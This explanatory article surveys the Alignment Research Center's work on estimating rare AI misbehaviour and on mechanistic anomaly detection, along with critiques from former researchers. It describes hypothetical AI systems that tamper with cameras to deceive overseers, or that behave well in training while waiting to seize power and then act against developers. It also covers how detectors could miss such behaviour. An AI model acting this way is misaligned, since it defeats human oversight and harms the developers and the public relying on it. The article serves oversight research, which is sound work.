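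A simple case shows how the two kinds of reasoning could work together. Suppose x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and M misbehaves when x is above 3. If the true mean is 0, M misbehaves on 0.135% of inputs. With 100 examples, there is an 87% chance that none is above 3, so counting failures would probably give an estimate of 0. But the average of the examples will typically be within about 0.1 of the true mean, and calculating from that average then gives an estimate between about 0.10% and 0.19%.

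This works only if the assumption of a normal distribution is right, and real prompts have no such formula. Someone could instead define D as the output of another network that turns random numbers into realistic prompts. That makes the question formal, but the second network would also have learned from real data, so G would need an explanation of that network too.

The difficulty of an oversight question therefore depends on both how formal it is and how well anyone can explain M:

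| Question | Is it formal? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How often is an output of a wide random network above 3? | yes | depth, since ARC's methods work best on shallow networks |
| How often does a chatbot respond to ten random words with at least 100 words that end in a certain threat? | yes, if it uses no outside tools | nobody can explain the trained model |
| How often will C flag M's answers to real users? | only with a formal model of what users write | that model may be wrong |
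| How often will M cause real harm? | no | C is only a substitute for human judgement of harm |

Matolcsi posed the chatbot question and considers it clearly impossible to answer reliably, because a story can reach the threat in so many unlikely ways. If the chatbot can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there, so the question is no longer purely formal. According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that the estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge of the probability. He writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that meant.

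### Outputs with an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid having to define a catastrophe. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced it with a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The aim is to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that somebody will tamper with the cameras. For a system that guards the diamond, the method would have three steps:

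1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and people are sure that nobody tampered with them.
2. Find an explanation of why the system's actions lead to this picture. In these cases, the reason is always that the diamond is still there.
3. For each new action, check whether the same explanation accounts for the picture, and flag the action if it doesn't.

People still have to supply good examples, but they don't have to describe the tampering in advance. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope as detecting bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

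The difficulty is deciding what counts as the usual reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second of his three posts, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The guarding system shoots them down with a swarm of its own. This saves the diamond in a way that resembles nothing in the examples, so a detector would probably raise a false alarm. Other ARC researchers agreed that this would happen in outlandish cases, but Matolcsi expects that even a new type of drill might be enough to cause it. Neither side could test its view, because nobody had an algorithm.

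Defining "usual" more broadly creates the opposite problem. A model that has been waiting for a chance to seize power behaves well during training because that helps it gain power later. When it acts against its developers, it does so for the same reason, so a broad definition would not count the action as unusual.

ARC also studied an easier version with a precise definition of an anomaly. A slow, trusted model T and a fast, untrusted model U solve the same tasks, and the detector has to flag cases where U's answer differs from T's without running T. ARC hoped to find parts of U that correspond to parts of T. In Matolcsi's counterexample, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation of a game, while U is a neural network that recognizes good moves. They often choose the same move, but he sees no prospect of matching the network's internal values to steps of the exhaustive search.

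For the original version, ARC's answer to false alarms relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose the system has altered two cameras to show a diamond that is gone. If we remove half of its actions, one camera shows the diamond and the other doesn't. If the system had instead guarded the vault without tampering, removing half of its actions might let a thief in, but the cameras would still agree. A detector could therefore use a predictive model to estimate what the cameras would show after various partial versions of a plan, and flag the plan if some of those versions produce contradictory pictures.

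Matolcsi considers this test clever but gives a case where it fails. If a robber is trying to alter both cameras and the system protects both, removing half of the system's actions leaves one camera altered, so the detector flags the system even though it was guarding honestly. ARC acknowledged this weakness but did not propose a solution. Matolcsi also doubts that the test needs heuristic explanations, since researchers could delete or disturb parts of a plan with cruder methods.

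*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, tested a wide range of practical detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal features. The detectors caught anomalies well on some tasks but not on others. They rely on a simpler idea than ARC's proposal to compare each output with an explanation of the model's usual behaviour.

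By 2026, ARC had mostly set the idea aside. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author cannot say how the idea would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

### What an explanation may take for granted

Matolcsi's greatest fear is that an explanation of a model's behavior could hide the deception it should reveal. An explanation has to take some facts as given. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why the text did. The deception could stay hidden if one of the given facts is that the model behaves well when asked to.

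Trying to explain too much is also a problem. Suppose M has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use up its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything about deception. Matolcsi saw no way to make the search explain only what matters.

In 2026, an ARC researcher replied that this problem had largely disappeared, because ARC no longer looks for an explanation of one chosen behaviour. The explanation π should instead describe all the structure that training has put into M. Details without structure need no space in π, because G handles them by computing for longer. The method would still take some facts about the outside world as given, but it would favour simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". It would not adopt "M always behaves well when asked to", because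 that claim is about as complicated as M itself.

This answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not yet built the method for trained networks of any size. The researcher also acknowledged that choosing which facts about the world to learn is still a problem of allocating effort, and that ARC has worked on this problem less.

Another objection is that if M hires people or builds another AI system, it may be hard to avoid explaining their behavior by their abilities and aims. We explain the food on a shop's shelves this way when we say that the staff are competent and that stocking shelves is their job. But a similar explanation, that a capable system wants the cameras to show a diamond, fits an honest guard and a thief equally well. The 2026 reply largely accepts this objection. It offers no guarantee that an aligned system will build aligned successors, and the hope is only to give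 such a system the same techniques as human researchers.

ARC plans to build explanations during training, so a company that only refines an older model might have to train a new one from scratch. Matolcsi thought ARC accepted this and that it could be fatal to the plan.

He also offers a possible mathematical counterexample to the idea that every striking fact has a short reason. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows are perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. He concludes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

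### Proof and statistics in one system

A mathematician who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC raised a more basic objection, that proofs and statistical arguments have nothing deep in common and no single system could combine them. For example, a quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so independence predicts that 1 in 24 is a multiple of both. The true figure is 1 in 12, because all multiples of 4 or 6 are even, and among even numbers the two properties are independent, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3.

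But to know that divisibility by 4 and divisibility by 6 are independent among even numbers, we have to prove that a number is divisible by both exactly when it is a multiple of 12. Once we have that proof, we don't need the presumption of independence. On this view, simple statistical patterns are common in mathematics just as they are in nature, and their success isn't evidence for a general theory of heuristic arguments.

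The mathematician withdrew the general objection in 2025, after considering circuits with surprising behaviour. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if a certain theorem is false or a scrambling function produces 100 zeros. Fully explaining why it almost always outputs 0 requires a proof to rule out the first case and a presumption of independence to estimate the probability of the second at about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. So if surprising behaviour always has a reason, a language for describing those reasons must include both kinds of argument.

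Some of the criticism remains. The mathematician still expects that some true statements have no proof and that cryptography can hide others, which would make a fully general system unrealistic. The mathematician thinks ARC would do better to study particular systems in detail than to pursue universal questions in logic. ARC's recent work on random networks is closer to that advice than its 2022 paper was.

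### Use as safety evidence

Developers can't yet rely on such estimates for their most capable models. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of random mathematics problems from a simple distribution. Anyone can give them to GPT-5.6 and count how many it solves, but Christiano cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The probability of a rare catastrophe would be much harder to predict.

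According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Christiano joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit in September. The OpenAI Foundation says he also sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. These roles give ARC's founder some influence over how OpenAI judges safety, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI uses heuristic arguments.

Opinions differ widely on whether developers ever will. Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan works at about 0%, and thought that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.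 If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
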